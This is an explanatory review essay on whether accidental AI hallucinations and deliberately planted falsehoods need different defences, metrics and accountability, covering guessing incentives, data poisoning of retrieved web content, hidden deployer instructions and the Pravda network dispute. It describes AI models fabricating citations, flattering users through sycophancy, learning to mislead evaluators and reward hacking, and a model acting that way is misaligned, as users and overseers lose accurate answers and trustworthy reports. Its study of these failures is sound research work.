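# Accidental and deliberate AI-generated falsehoods: do they need different defences, metrics and accountability?

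## What makes an AI-generated falsehood accidental or deliberate?

AI-generated falsehoods are false statements in the output of artificial intelligence systems, especially the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Some are accidental. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) recounts how Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above search results, presented an April Fool's joke about microscopic bees powering computers as fact, though Google did not intend to mislead anyone. Other falsehoods are deliberate. The Star's *When 'poisoned' AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026) describes a chatbot that recommended a nonexistent smart wristband, the Apollo 9, to shoppers after someone deliberately put false information about it online.

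In both cases a system picked up false text from the web and repeated it as fact, and a reader who saw only the answers could not have told which was accidental. It is an open question whether the difference in how the falsehoods arose should change how people defend against them, count them and assign responsibility for them. Medicine has long made a similar distinction between staff errors and deliberate rule-breaking.

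### How a language model produces an answer

A falsehood can enter at any stage of a language model's development or deployment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers build a model in stages. In pre-training, they feed a neural network a huge amount of text from across the internet, and over weeks or months the network adjusts its internal connections until it predicts well how text continues. The resulting model has absorbed many facts, along with the errors in the text, and it produces likely continuations whether or not they are true. In post-training, people or automatic checks score the model's answers, and further training strengthens whatever scores well. The developer then connects the model to other software, such as a web search that fetches pages when a user asks a question and supplies them to the model for its answer. With tools and a goal, the model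 becomes an agent, which can browse, buy things or write software over many steps with little supervision, so a false statement may lead to an action before anyone has read it. The company that offers the system to the public is often not the developer. For example, a shop's customer service chatbot may run on another firm's model.

### Misinformation, disinformation and hallucination

The European Commission calls false or misleading content disinformation when someone spreads it to deceive or to secure economic or political gain, and misinformation when someone shares it without harmful intent. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026), a survey of regulation in this field, makes much the same distinction and gives rumours and urban legends as examples of misinformation. Shao uses "misinformation" more broadly, for any content that contradicts the best available evidence, whether it results from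 ignorance, error or deceit.

Misinformation is used here in the wide sense of false content, whatever the intention behind it. This sense suits AI output better because it is usually possible to establish that a chatbot's answer is false long before establishing whether anybody meant it to be. Disinformation is false content that someone made or spread in order to deceive. Either can be written by a person or a machine. *Beyond AI-Generated Labels* (2026) argues against treating "AI-generated" and "disinformation" as near-synonyms, since a person can fabricate harmful lies and an AI system can produce accurate teaching material.

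The main accidental kind is usually called hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Nothing in the request pointed towards any of those dates. Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess because training and testing reward guessing over admitting ignorance.

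Researchers have never agreed on a definition of "hallucination". In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reviewed 91 papers with the word in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Early work used the word for text that strayed from a source document, such as a summary with an invented detail. Later work extended it to faulty reasoning and to answers in which the model admits doubt. Kim and colleagues want to reserve it for confident errors, because a flat assertion, unlike "I'm not sure, but maybe", gives the reader no cue to check it. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 agreed that confident errors should be distinguished from hedged ones, but only four had done so in their own work.

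Even this strict definition ignores intention, so a chatbot that confidently recommends the Apollo 9 would count as hallucinating. To separate accidental falsehoods from deliberate ones, the definition needs one more condition: a hallucination is a plausible but false or unsupported statement that a model produces without anyone steering it to do so.

### Whose intention?

An AI-generated falsehood is deliberate if at least one party, whether a person or a model, intended it, and accidental if none did. The distinction is difficult to apply mostly because AI output involves several parties, any of which could have had the intention.

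The early classification in *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?* (2023) depends only on the user's intent. It counts a falsehood as intentional if the user requested misleading text, and as unintentional if the user innocently requested, for example, a news item and received an invented one. This scheme doesn't fit the Apollo 9 case, where the falsehood was planned but the shopper who typed the question was innocent. *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models* (2023) comes closer to covering such cases. Its threat model (an account of what could go wrong, through whom, by which route and with what harm) treats both hallucinations and planned disinformation as pollution of the same body of text. It also includes a malicious actor who pollutes that text so that a question-answering system will give the answers the actor wants. A more general solution is to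 classify who or what caused the falsehood separately from whether it was intended. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database that sorts AI risks by entity, intent and timing, does this. Its compilers were able to classify 1,480 of 1,725 entries this way; for another 136, the source documents contained too little information to judge.

Four parties matter for falsehoods, and the user is the simplest case. According to studies surveyed in *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026), people with something to gain can prompt a general-purpose model for fluent, news-like misinformation with very little effort. The model then works as a writing tool.

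An outsider can influence a model's answers through what it reads, without typing the prompt or running the system. Thomas Germain, a BBC reporter, published an article on his own website claiming that he was a world-champion hot-dog eater. eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews were repeating the claim by the next day. Whether such a falsehood is deliberate depends on what the outsider intended. The writer of the April Fool's piece about bees also put a falsehood online, but presumably for readers who would get the joke, so Google's answer was still an accident.

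Developers, who train models, and deployers, who put them into service, are another party. Either could deliberately build in a falsehood, for example by instructing a shop's chatbot to deny a known defect, but they can also produce one as a by-product. *Beyond Misinformation* (Shao, 2025), an earlier version of the same argument, cites rules meant to counter stereotypes that led an AI system to misrepresent demographic distributions in the images it generated. The developer chose the rules but did not aim to cause the distortion, so it is an accident on the definition above, though the developer may still deserve blame.

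Whether the model itself can deceive deliberately is contested. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "strategic deception" only where there is evidence that the model pursues an objective, represents misleading the recipient as a way to advance it, and selects its output on that basis. Applying this condition requires no view on machine consciousness.

### One sentence, five origins

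Shi and colleagues also supply an example that shows how little the output reveals. Suppose a chatbot tells a user: "This supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety." The claim is false. They describe three ways in which it could arise within the model:

1. The model lacks accurate information about the supplement and completes the sentence in the way such sentences usually go.
2. The model has access to mixed or negative evidence, but the user appears to believe in the supplement, and training on human feedback rewarded agreement over accuracy. Researchers call this habit sycophancy.
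3. The model has an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, which the user's good opinion of the supplement serves.

Their taxonomy leaves out attacks by people on or through the model. Two human origins therefore belong on the list as well:

4. A seller prompts a model for exactly this claim and pastes it into an advertisement.
5. An outsider publishes pages that make the claim, the chatbot's web search finds them, and the model repeats it to someone who asked an honest question.

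The false sentence is the same in all five cases. It is accidental when the model lacks the relevant knowledge. On the most natural reading, it is also accidental when the model has learned to agree with users, because a company that trains for approval wants satisfied customers and has no view on supplements. That case is closer to deliberate, however, because the model has information that contradicts the sentence. When the user's belief serves the model's objective, the falsehood is deliberate and attributable to the model. In the seller's and outsider's cases, it is attributable to a person, and in the outsider's case both the model and the user are innocent.

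The term "deception" does not always imply intent. Shi and colleagues define it as output that systematically induces or maintains false beliefs, whatever produced it. Their definition covers all three of the model's own routes to falsehood, including plain hallucination, which a regulator would never call disinformation.

The human origins have close real-world counterparts. Maldita.es' *From Doctors to Healers* (2026), an investigation by a Spanish fact-checking outlet, identified 232 Facebook accounts and pages, with more than 81.5 million followers between them, that posted AI-generated health content and steered people towards supplements, guides and books. In 36.2% of cases they published videos with AI-generated characters posing as doctors. One such "doctor" claimed that four fruits starve cancer cells and offered an ebook to anyone who commented "NATURAL". A digital watermark showed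 that Google's tools had generated the video, but not whether a model or a person had written the claim. The case is therefore good evidence of the sellers' aims but weaker evidence of the model's role in the wording.

*Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026) reports a case of manipulation by outsiders, in which companies selling peptides spammed a Reddit forum for "biohackers" to influence what ChatGPT and Google tell people. According to eWeek, the BBC found similar tactics around medical supplements.

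A seller who sincerely believes in the pills is harder to classify, because they want the claim made but do not want it to be false. The European Commission's definition may still cover this case, since it includes an intention to secure economic gain as an alternative to an intention to deceive. A definition based only on intent to deceive would exclude it. A seller who never checked whether the claim was true is similarly hard to classify.

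Shi and colleagues treat finding the cause of a falsehood as a matter of finding the best-supported explanation, which no one can do from the words alone. When the origin is human, the evidence is at least familiar. A log of prompts would reveal the seller's role, and a list of the pages the system retrieved would point towards the outsider. But the companies hold those records. Menczer (2026) argues in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that when AI health guidance causes harm, no record exists outside the platform and users have no channel for reporting it. A doctor whose patient has acted on the supplement claim will normally have, at most, the sentence itself as evidence.

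### Does the origin matter?

Shao argues that hallucinations are a distinct form of misinformation. Misinformation research attributes human falsehoods to cognitive bias, motivated reasoning (believing what one would like to be true) or attempts to deceive. On Shao's view, a language model has no beliefs about the matter and does not wish to persuade anyone. Yet standard remedies are often designed with an intentional communicator in mind. Shao's examples include fact-checking and accuracy nudges (prompts that remind people to consider whether something is true). A hallucination often has no identifiable author or agenda, so people may be less likely to challenge it.

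Shao arranges hallucinations and other falsehoods on a ring according to how much human control went into each. Deepfakes made with malicious intent and errors caused by badly written prompts are at the bottom, where control is high. Distortions caused by guardrails, as in the images above, are also at the bottom, but on the side where human influence is less direct. Hallucinations are at the top because a person starts the process by asking something, but the particular falsehood emerges from the system. Shao calls the framework provisional and treats the idea that hallucinations are especially persuasive as untested.

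The argument is stronger on how falsehoods are produced than on how to remedy them. A fact-checker who writes that no good trial supports the supplement has corrected the claim for all five origins, without having to decide who was speaking. Fact-checking is harder when a chatbot gives a false answer once, to one person, in private, because there is no public claim to check. That is just as true when an outsider planted the answer. Shao's ring also doesn't separate accident from intent, since it puts an honest user's clumsy prompt on the same arc as a malicious deepfake. It shows that machine-made falsehoods come about differently from human ones, but not whether accidental and deliberate machine-made falsehoods need different treatment.

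The origin of a falsehood may seem irrelevant to the person who reads it. Someone who gives up treatment for anxiety because of a false claim is equally badly off whether a model guessed it or a seller paid for it. A post on a BMJ blog about medical ethics gives the example of an AI answer from Google that natural supplements can replace antidepressants for mild depression, and warns that readers may stop their medication, delay treatment or advise others to do the same. The European Commission defines misinformation by its lack of harmful intent but adds that its effects can still be harmful. Shao leaves open whether hallucinations shape beliefs in the same way as older kinds of misinformation.

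The objection is right for a single reading, and it is a good reason for protections that work at the point of reading and ignore motive. It has less force over time, because a seller whose prompt fails can reword it, while a gap in a model's knowledge doesn't adapt to corrections. Planted claims are also likely to cluster where there is money to make, while accidents should cluster where there is little reliable text. Shao mentions early evidence that ChatGPT invented only 0.6% of its references on scientific topics with a broad consensus, far below what earlier studies had found.

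Whether these differences are large enough to act on depends on how they affect defences, metrics and accountability. Training a model to admit ignorance might remove the supplement claim where the cause is missing knowledge, but it is much less clear what it would do when a seller demands the claim or a forum is full of planted praise. A tester can estimate how often a model errs on ordinary health questions, but the number of planted falsehoods varies with how much effort people put into planting them, so a score that mixes the two may not describe either accurately. It is also unclear who should answer to the person who gave up treatment. It could be the developer, the company that ran the chatbot, the seller or the author of the planted pages, and in some cases none of them meant any harm.

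## Why do models state falsehoods that nobody intended?

DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, probably because few web pages mention the date and the model had little chance to learn it. Kalai and colleagues formalised this explanation in a theorem about how often a model must err. Models also make errors that missing knowledge doesn't explain. They repeat errors they learned from their training text, misreport documents they have just retrieved, and get questions wrong that they answer correctly when worded differently.

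### Facts that training text barely covers

The theorem concerns a base model, one that has been pre-trained but not post-trained. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that is good at producing valid sentences can also be used to judge whether a given sentence is valid, so producing valid sentences is at least as hard as recognising them.

To see how the conversion works, imagine a quiz. Half of its items are valid sentences from the same distribution as the training text, and half are random picks from a list E of plausible errors. The quiz-taker looks up the probability that the model gives to each sentence and marks the sentence valid if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors on the list. A model that seldom produces errors gives nearly all of them very low probabilities, so the rule works well. Conversely, if no method does well on the quiz, the model must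 be giving substantial probability to errors. The exact relation is:

error rate ≥ 2 × (share of quiz items misjudged) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid sentences. It is small compared with |E| in cases like birthdays, where each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to sentences above the threshold and their total probability in the training distribution. Pre-training tends to shrink this gap, because closing it improves the model's predictions.

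No method can do well on a quiz about birthdays that the training text never mentions. To estimate how common such gaps are, Kalai and colleagues count the facts that appear exactly once. The idea comes from Alan Turing: if many of the facts in a sample turn up only once, the sample has probably missed many others entirely. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The full bound, which holds with at least 99% probability, is:

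error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The singleton rate is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, N is the number of training examples, and |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question. For a perfectly calibrated model, the correction terms lower the 20% floor only to about 18% with 100 million examples, but to under 8% with one million, so the bound is weak for small collections of facts.

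The bound also assumes that the training text contains no errors, that users' questions resemble those in training, that each question has a single correct answer with one way of writing it, and that no pattern links one answer to another. Kalai and colleagues expect messier text and less familiar questions to raise the error rate, so the first two assumptions make the lower bound conservative. The last assumption is more restrictive because it limits the singleton bound to arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's date of birth. A model can't work these out from a pattern, as it can the plural of a word it has rarely seen.

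This account doesn't explain invented references well. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of the argument published in *Nature* in 2026, notes that publications usually appear many times, on CVs, personal web pages and journal sites. Their singleton rate should therefore be low, yet models are notorious for making them up. The suggested explanation is that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. A similar mismatch between model and task explains why DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in ten trials. The model processes text in chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE" rather than individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out step by step before answering, counts correctly.

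### Grading that rewards a guess

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but the tests developers use to compare models discourage it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, might score it below an answer with factual errors. On a test that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise, any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Developers choose data and training methods partly by their effect on such scores, so, the argument goes, they end up with models that guess.

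Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero. If a guess has probability p of being right, its expected score is p − (1−p) × t/(1−t), which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points (the 2025 preprint misprints this as 2). A guess with a 60% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model does better by abstaining. Under right-or-wrong grading, the same guess has an expected score of +0.6.

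| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score of a guess with a 60% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (right-or-wrong grading) | 0 | +0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 |

The *Nature* version compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini was more accurate, answering 20.6% of the questions correctly against GPT-5-mini's 16.0%. But o4-mini was wrong on 76.8% of the questions and GPT-5-mini on only 20.8%, because GPT-5-mini declined to answer most of them. When told that wrong answers carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini declined just 1.5% of the questions, and its accuracy rose to 21.8% and its error rate to 76.7%. Its knowledge had not changed, so nearly all of the extra errors came from guessing.

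The same work tested a simple safeguard on four larger models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5. Each model answered each question twice and abstained if its answers conflicted. All four made fewer errors, but their accuracy also fell, with Gemini 3 Pro's dropping from 71% to 61%. A developer who cared about the headline accuracy score would have a reason to leave the safeguard out.

Incentives don't fully explain these falsehoods. When told they would lose 3 or 9 points per error, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so a model that always declined to answer would have scored higher. The four models abstained more as the penalty rose, but they still overestimated their chances of being right.

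### Can training remove hallucination?

Some theorists had already argued that nothing could eliminate hallucinations entirely. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) counts any failure to reproduce the output of a computable function as a hallucination, and proves that every model must hallucinate on some inputs, whatever its design or training data. But the proof doesn't establish how often users will encounter these failures. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki and He, 2025) proves that enough good training data can make hallucinations vanishingly rare.

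Kalai and colleagues argue more simply that hallucination is not inevitable because a model can abstain. A program that answers a fixed list of questions from stored answers, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates. They say hallucination is inevitable only for base models, and that post-training can remove the calibration that causes it.

Two later works restate the pessimistic case. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) calculates that a model would need more text than any feasible corpus contains to get millions of rare facts right at once. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that a model which produces statements absent from its training data will, with high probability, sometimes produce false ones, and that more data alone can't prevent this. Neither result refutes the point about abstention, because the first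 concerns a model that has to answer everything and the second builds on a 2024 framework that doesn't treat "I don't know" differently from other outputs. But both show why the calculator-and-list program is an unattractive solution, since people use language models largely to get statements that nobody has written down before.

The disagreement is therefore about how many correct answers a model must withhold to avoid errors. In a simulation in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), a well-calibrated model starts with a 25% error rate. To reduce that to 5%, it has to withhold 52% of its correct answers. Calibration doesn't prevent this loss. If a model is right three times in four when it is 75% confident, it is calibrated at that level, but its confidence doesn't distinguish the one wrong answer from the three correct ones. Withholding all four removes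 one error but also loses three correct answers. The 52% figure depends on how well the simulated model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and a model that separated them better would lose fewer correct answers.

Training experiments give some support to the optimists. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes training Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with equal rewards for correct answers and admissions of uncertainty, and no reward for errors. The model then abstained on 55.2% of questions in the PopQA test set and 27.5% in GPQA. It would otherwise have got most of these questions wrong, and its accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms. Evidently the model already had some usable signal of its own ignorance, which its earlier training had not taught it to act on.

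The reward has to be chosen carefully, however. In experiments described in *KARL* (2026), models trained with right-or-wrong rewards stopped abstaining entirely, which is more direct evidence for the effect of grading than any survey of benchmarks. But a fixed scheme of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error could make models abstain far too often. Early in training, many groups of sampled answers contained only errors and abstentions, so abstaining earned the highest reward in those groups. Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule gives the right incentive to a model whose confidence is already well calibrated, but it doesn't guarantee that training will produce such a model.

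### False text and misread text

The theorem assumes that the training text is true, but real training text contains falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues list "garbage in, garbage out" among the causes of error but don't analyse it formally. A base model that repeats a popular myth is working as trained, because its output matches the text it learned from. Das and Srivastava's framework even counts such a myth as a fact, because it defines a fact as any statement that the source of the training text can produce. Rewards for admitting uncertainty are likely to help less here, since a model trained on the same false claim thousands of times is unlikely to be uncertain about it. Other post-training does help, and Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that it reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Shao's *New sources of inaccuracy?* also raises the risk of a loop in which later models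 train on the published errors of earlier ones.

Searching the web gives a model fresh text but also creates new ways to go wrong. The model can take a joke for fact, as Google's AI Overview did with the bee-powered computers. The search may return the wrong document, or the model may garble the right one. The model may also invent an answer that the document doesn't contain. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) tests for this last failure separately, by checking whether a model invents a value that is missing from a document it has received. An earlier classification of hallucinations by cause, which covered gaps in knowledge, outdated knowledge and faulty reasoning, had no category for it.

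Models can invent text even when the source is complete. Shao cites Whisper, OpenAI's speech transcription system, which added fabricated content to transcripts of medical conversations. Search does not change the incentive to guess either, because right-or-wrong grading still favours an answer over an admission of failure when the search finds nothing conclusive. Naboulsi (2026) quotes error rates of 17% to 33% for commercial legal research tools, which consult a database of case law before they answer, in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*.

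### Wrong answers to questions a model can answer

In the cases so far, the model lacked the correct information or had a bad source. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, looked for errors with neither cause. They asked three small open models trivia and general-knowledge questions, sampling six answers to each. They counted a model as knowing the answer if all six were correct and as ignorant if none was, and set aside the remaining questions.

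Then they asked the known questions again with different text around them. The mildest version told the model to be factual and precise. Another, written with typing errors, described two anxious students called Alice and Bob. The harshest put three questions with wrong answers before the real one. Across all versions, the models gave wrong answers to between 4% and 24% of the questions they had previously answered correctly six times out of six. The wrong answers in the prompt caused the most errors, but even the request for precision produced error rates of 4% to 12%. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when asked to be factual.

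Simhi and colleagues next added an instruction to answer accurately "regardless of any issues in the text". It corrected between 9% and 51% of the errors on questions whose answers the model knew, but only about 1% to 3% of the errors that came from ignorance. This is good evidence that the two kinds of error have different causes, since no wording can bring out an answer that the model never learned. Simple classifiers using the models' internal activity could also tell them apart better than chance. The division would be less clear in practice, because the experiment excluded questions that a model answers correctly only some of the time.

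Naboulsi used citations to separate inability from incentive. The study put 900 questions about US case law, science and medicine to 12 versions of open models, taken from different stages of training. A third of the questions had well-known sources, a third had real but obscure ones, and a third had no correct source. A model is unlikely to have memorised an obscure source and can't have memorised a nonexistent one, so it is about equally unable to give a correct citation in both cases. If inability alone caused fabrication, models should fabricate about as often in both groups. If training had rewarded citation-shaped answers, Naboulsi expected fabrication to rise most where the incentive to fabricate was strongest.

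Post-training raised the overall rate of fabricated citations from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking for sources sharply increased fabrication in post-trained models but not in base models, and the difference between the two effects was 47.8 percentage points. A separate condition that asked for equally long answers without citations showed that length alone didn't explain the increase. Fabrication was predicted to concentrate on the most tempting questions, but this pattern didn't appear, even after Naboulsi added three more model versions to make the test more sensitive.

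This could be reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a measure while doing worse at what the measure stands for. Naboulsi's verdict is "possibly, but not proven". Instruction-following could also explain the numbers, because a model trained to follow instructions will supply citations on request whether or not it has real ones. Either way, most of these fabrications appeared only after post-training, so the statistics of rare facts can't fully explain them. A careless grader could make the problem worse. Naboulsi built an automatic judge that scored only surface features of citations, and it preferred the post-trained models' output 86% of the time, mainly because that output contained more citations.

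### Agreeing with the user

People rating answers can also be careless by favouring those that agree with them. Training on their ratings then strengthens agreement along with whatever else they liked, which is how sycophancy arises in cases like the supplement claim. Neither the developer nor the user intends the falsehood in such cases.

Whether the model itself intends the falsehood is harder to settle. Shi and colleagues think that most current sycophancy is a by-product of training. They add that a model sufficiently aware of its situation could agree with users because it represents agreement as the way to get good ratings.

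Naboulsi describes earlier experiments that come close to this line. In a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, models trained on human feedback learned to mislead their evaluators, although nobody had trained them to do so. In 2026 Qi and colleagues trained a model in 80 environments they had identified as open to reward hacking, and found signs that it was trying to please the grader in 27% of episodes. These signs are closer to evidence of an aim because they come from the model's reasoning about how it would be graded. But they had picked the environments for their weaknesses, and they were not studying false statements to ordinary users.

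Simhi and colleagues' method suggests a way to rule out ignorance. A tester could ask about the supplement neutrally several times, then ask again as someone who firmly believes in it. A model that answers the neutral question correctly every time but agrees with the believer has the right answer available. This wouldn't show that it meant to mislead, since three wrong answers in a prompt were enough to make models answer incorrectly even with no user to please. Without further evidence of intent, the sycophantic answer counts as accidental.

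## How do people put falsehoods into AI output on purpose?

People can deliberately get a falsehood into a model's output in four ways. A user can ask the model to write it. A deployer can add it to the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. An outsider can publish it where the model will read it. An attacker can wait for the model to make an accidental error and then exploit that error. The last two methods don't require an account with the developer, so records of who prompted what won't reveal the people who use them.

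### Users who ask for a falsehood

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian campaign in Latin America called "Dark Clark". According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, the operators set up a fake research organisation, the Social Research Center, whose local staff apparently didn't know whom they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. Some of these fakes spread so widely that fact-checkers addressed them and officials publicly denied them.

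The people behind such campaigns also used ChatGPT to write internal reports boasting of their results, including a response from a member of the European Parliament. Those reports are weak evidence, since the people writing them had superiors to impress. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), OpenAI's own assessment was that campaigns that placed stories in established media seemed to reach more people than those that relied on fake social media accounts. An Iranian operation in the same OpenAI report did both. It placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one with almost 2 million Facebook followers, under the names of seven invented journalists. The comments it generated for social media drew few likes, views or replies.

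Researchers grade an influence operation's reach on the six-level Breakout Scale. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) covers a Chinese operation that falsely claimed someone had compromised ChatGPT users' data. OpenAI put it in Category One, for activity on a single platform with no sign of spread beyond it. In these cases the model made writing easier, but the operators still had to find an audience. However, OpenAI can only describe operations it has caught, and better-hidden campaigns may be more successful.

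Many deliberate AI falsehoods are video or audio rather than text. Of the 112 cases in *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026), 58 misrepresented prominent politicians, most often through fake video or audio.

A chatbot can spread claims by arguing with people one at a time, without a newspaper to publish them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, compared models with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters who had researched the issues in advance. Participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The debaters moved participants 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did, and the models moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

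The models' advantage seems to have come from making more claims, about 37 checkable ones per conversation. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of that persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

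The persuasion in this experiment was deliberate, but many of the false claims were probably accidental, because the models were prompted to lead with information. A campaigner could therefore benefit from hallucinations without asking for them.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had nearly 4,000 Americans each discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it and had permission to lie. The models could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, and people rated the model as more informative when it argued for the theory than when it argued against it. But an instruction to give only accurate information greatly weakened the promotion of conspiracy theories, GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote them, and later corrections undid the increase in belief. How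 well a user can promote falsehoods this way depends heavily on what the developer allows.

The models' effect had also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9, when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after 5 to 10 months.

### Deployers with hidden instructions

Whoever deploys a chatbot can slant all its conversations at once through instructions that users never see. In 2025, someone at xAI altered these instructions for its chatbot Grok. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) measured the effect of a hidden slant by giving 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For some, the chatbot covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Others had an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

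Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't make people listen to a political argument.

This is good evidence about political opinions but weaker evidence about false facts. The covert chatbot could argue only when its subject came up, so many users may have seen few of its arguments. It also tried to change a view that people already held. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* cites a long-standing argument that factual understanding often changes with new evidence, while settled opinions change slowly. A shop's chatbot can more easily mislead a customer by denying a known defect, because the customer has asked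 about the defect and probably has no opinion on it.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

Outsiders who plant falsehoods also benefit from users' own questions. The fullest debate about whether they succeed is over the Pravda network, some 150 websites that republish claims from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, drew wide attention to the network with *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025).

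NewsGuard argued that the network's articles are written for machines to read. One of its English-language sites had only about 955 visitors a month, yet the network published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024. John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, told a meeting there in January 2025 that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". His remark is evidence that pro-Russian propagandists had the idea, but not that the network's operators shared it. The French agency Viginum traces the network to a web company in Crimea, not to Dougan.

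To measure the effect, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread, using three prompts for each claim. The "innocent" prompt was a neutral question, the "leading" prompt was worded as if the claim were true, and the "malign" prompt was designed to make the chatbot produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting round its safeguards. Of the 450 answers, 33% repeated the false claim, 48% debunked it and 18% did neither. President Zelensky had not banned Donald Trump's platform Truth Social, but when asked why he had, six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim as fact.

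Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, doubted that this kind of planting, known as "grooming", was the cause. They thought chatbots were running into data voids, topics that reliable sources barely cover. In April 2025 they put 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 from Manchester and Bern, four times in each city. Five prompts came from NewsGuard's report, three concerned claims that major media had widely debunked, and five matched obscure details in Pravda stories.

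Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported the false claim. Thirty-four answers (8%) cited a Pravda site, but only four of those used the site to support the claim. All 34 were responses to the NewsGuard prompts or the obscure ones, and nearly all came from Copilot.

In NewsGuard's test, 56 answers (12%) linked to false Pravda stories, which isn't far from the other study's citation rate of 8%. The rates at which answers repeated false claims differ much more, at 33% and 5%, and three features of the tests help to explain that difference.

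Malign prompts are the most important. They produced 150 of NewsGuard's 450 answers, and about 151 of the 450 (33%) repeated a falsehood. The Truth Social example shows that the chatbots also misled people who weren't seeking misinformation. But the 33% combines users who wanted a falsehood with users who wanted the truth, so it doesn't rule out that nearly all the false answers came from malign prompts.

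The definitions differ too. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a caveat, whereas Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed it. About ten of the answers in their study presented Pravda sites as one side of "conflicting reports". NewsGuard might have counted these as failures, but adding them would raise the 5% only to about 7%. Alyukov and colleagues also accuse NewsGuard of lumping together claims that the chatbot repeated and claims that it flagged as disinformation. That seems too strong, since NewsGuard's published definitions count an answer that classifies a claim as misinformation as a debunk.

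Timing may also have mattered. NewsGuard published its findings a month before the second test, so a chatbot that searched the web for one of the five reused claims could have found at least one more debunking.

A third test left out the malign prompts. The American broadcaster NPR ran it with NewsGuard and reported it in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). They chose 15 false claims that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. In July 2026 they asked six chatbots about each claim twice, once neutrally and once as if it were true, and compared the answers with results from four search engines, three of which also showed AI summaries.

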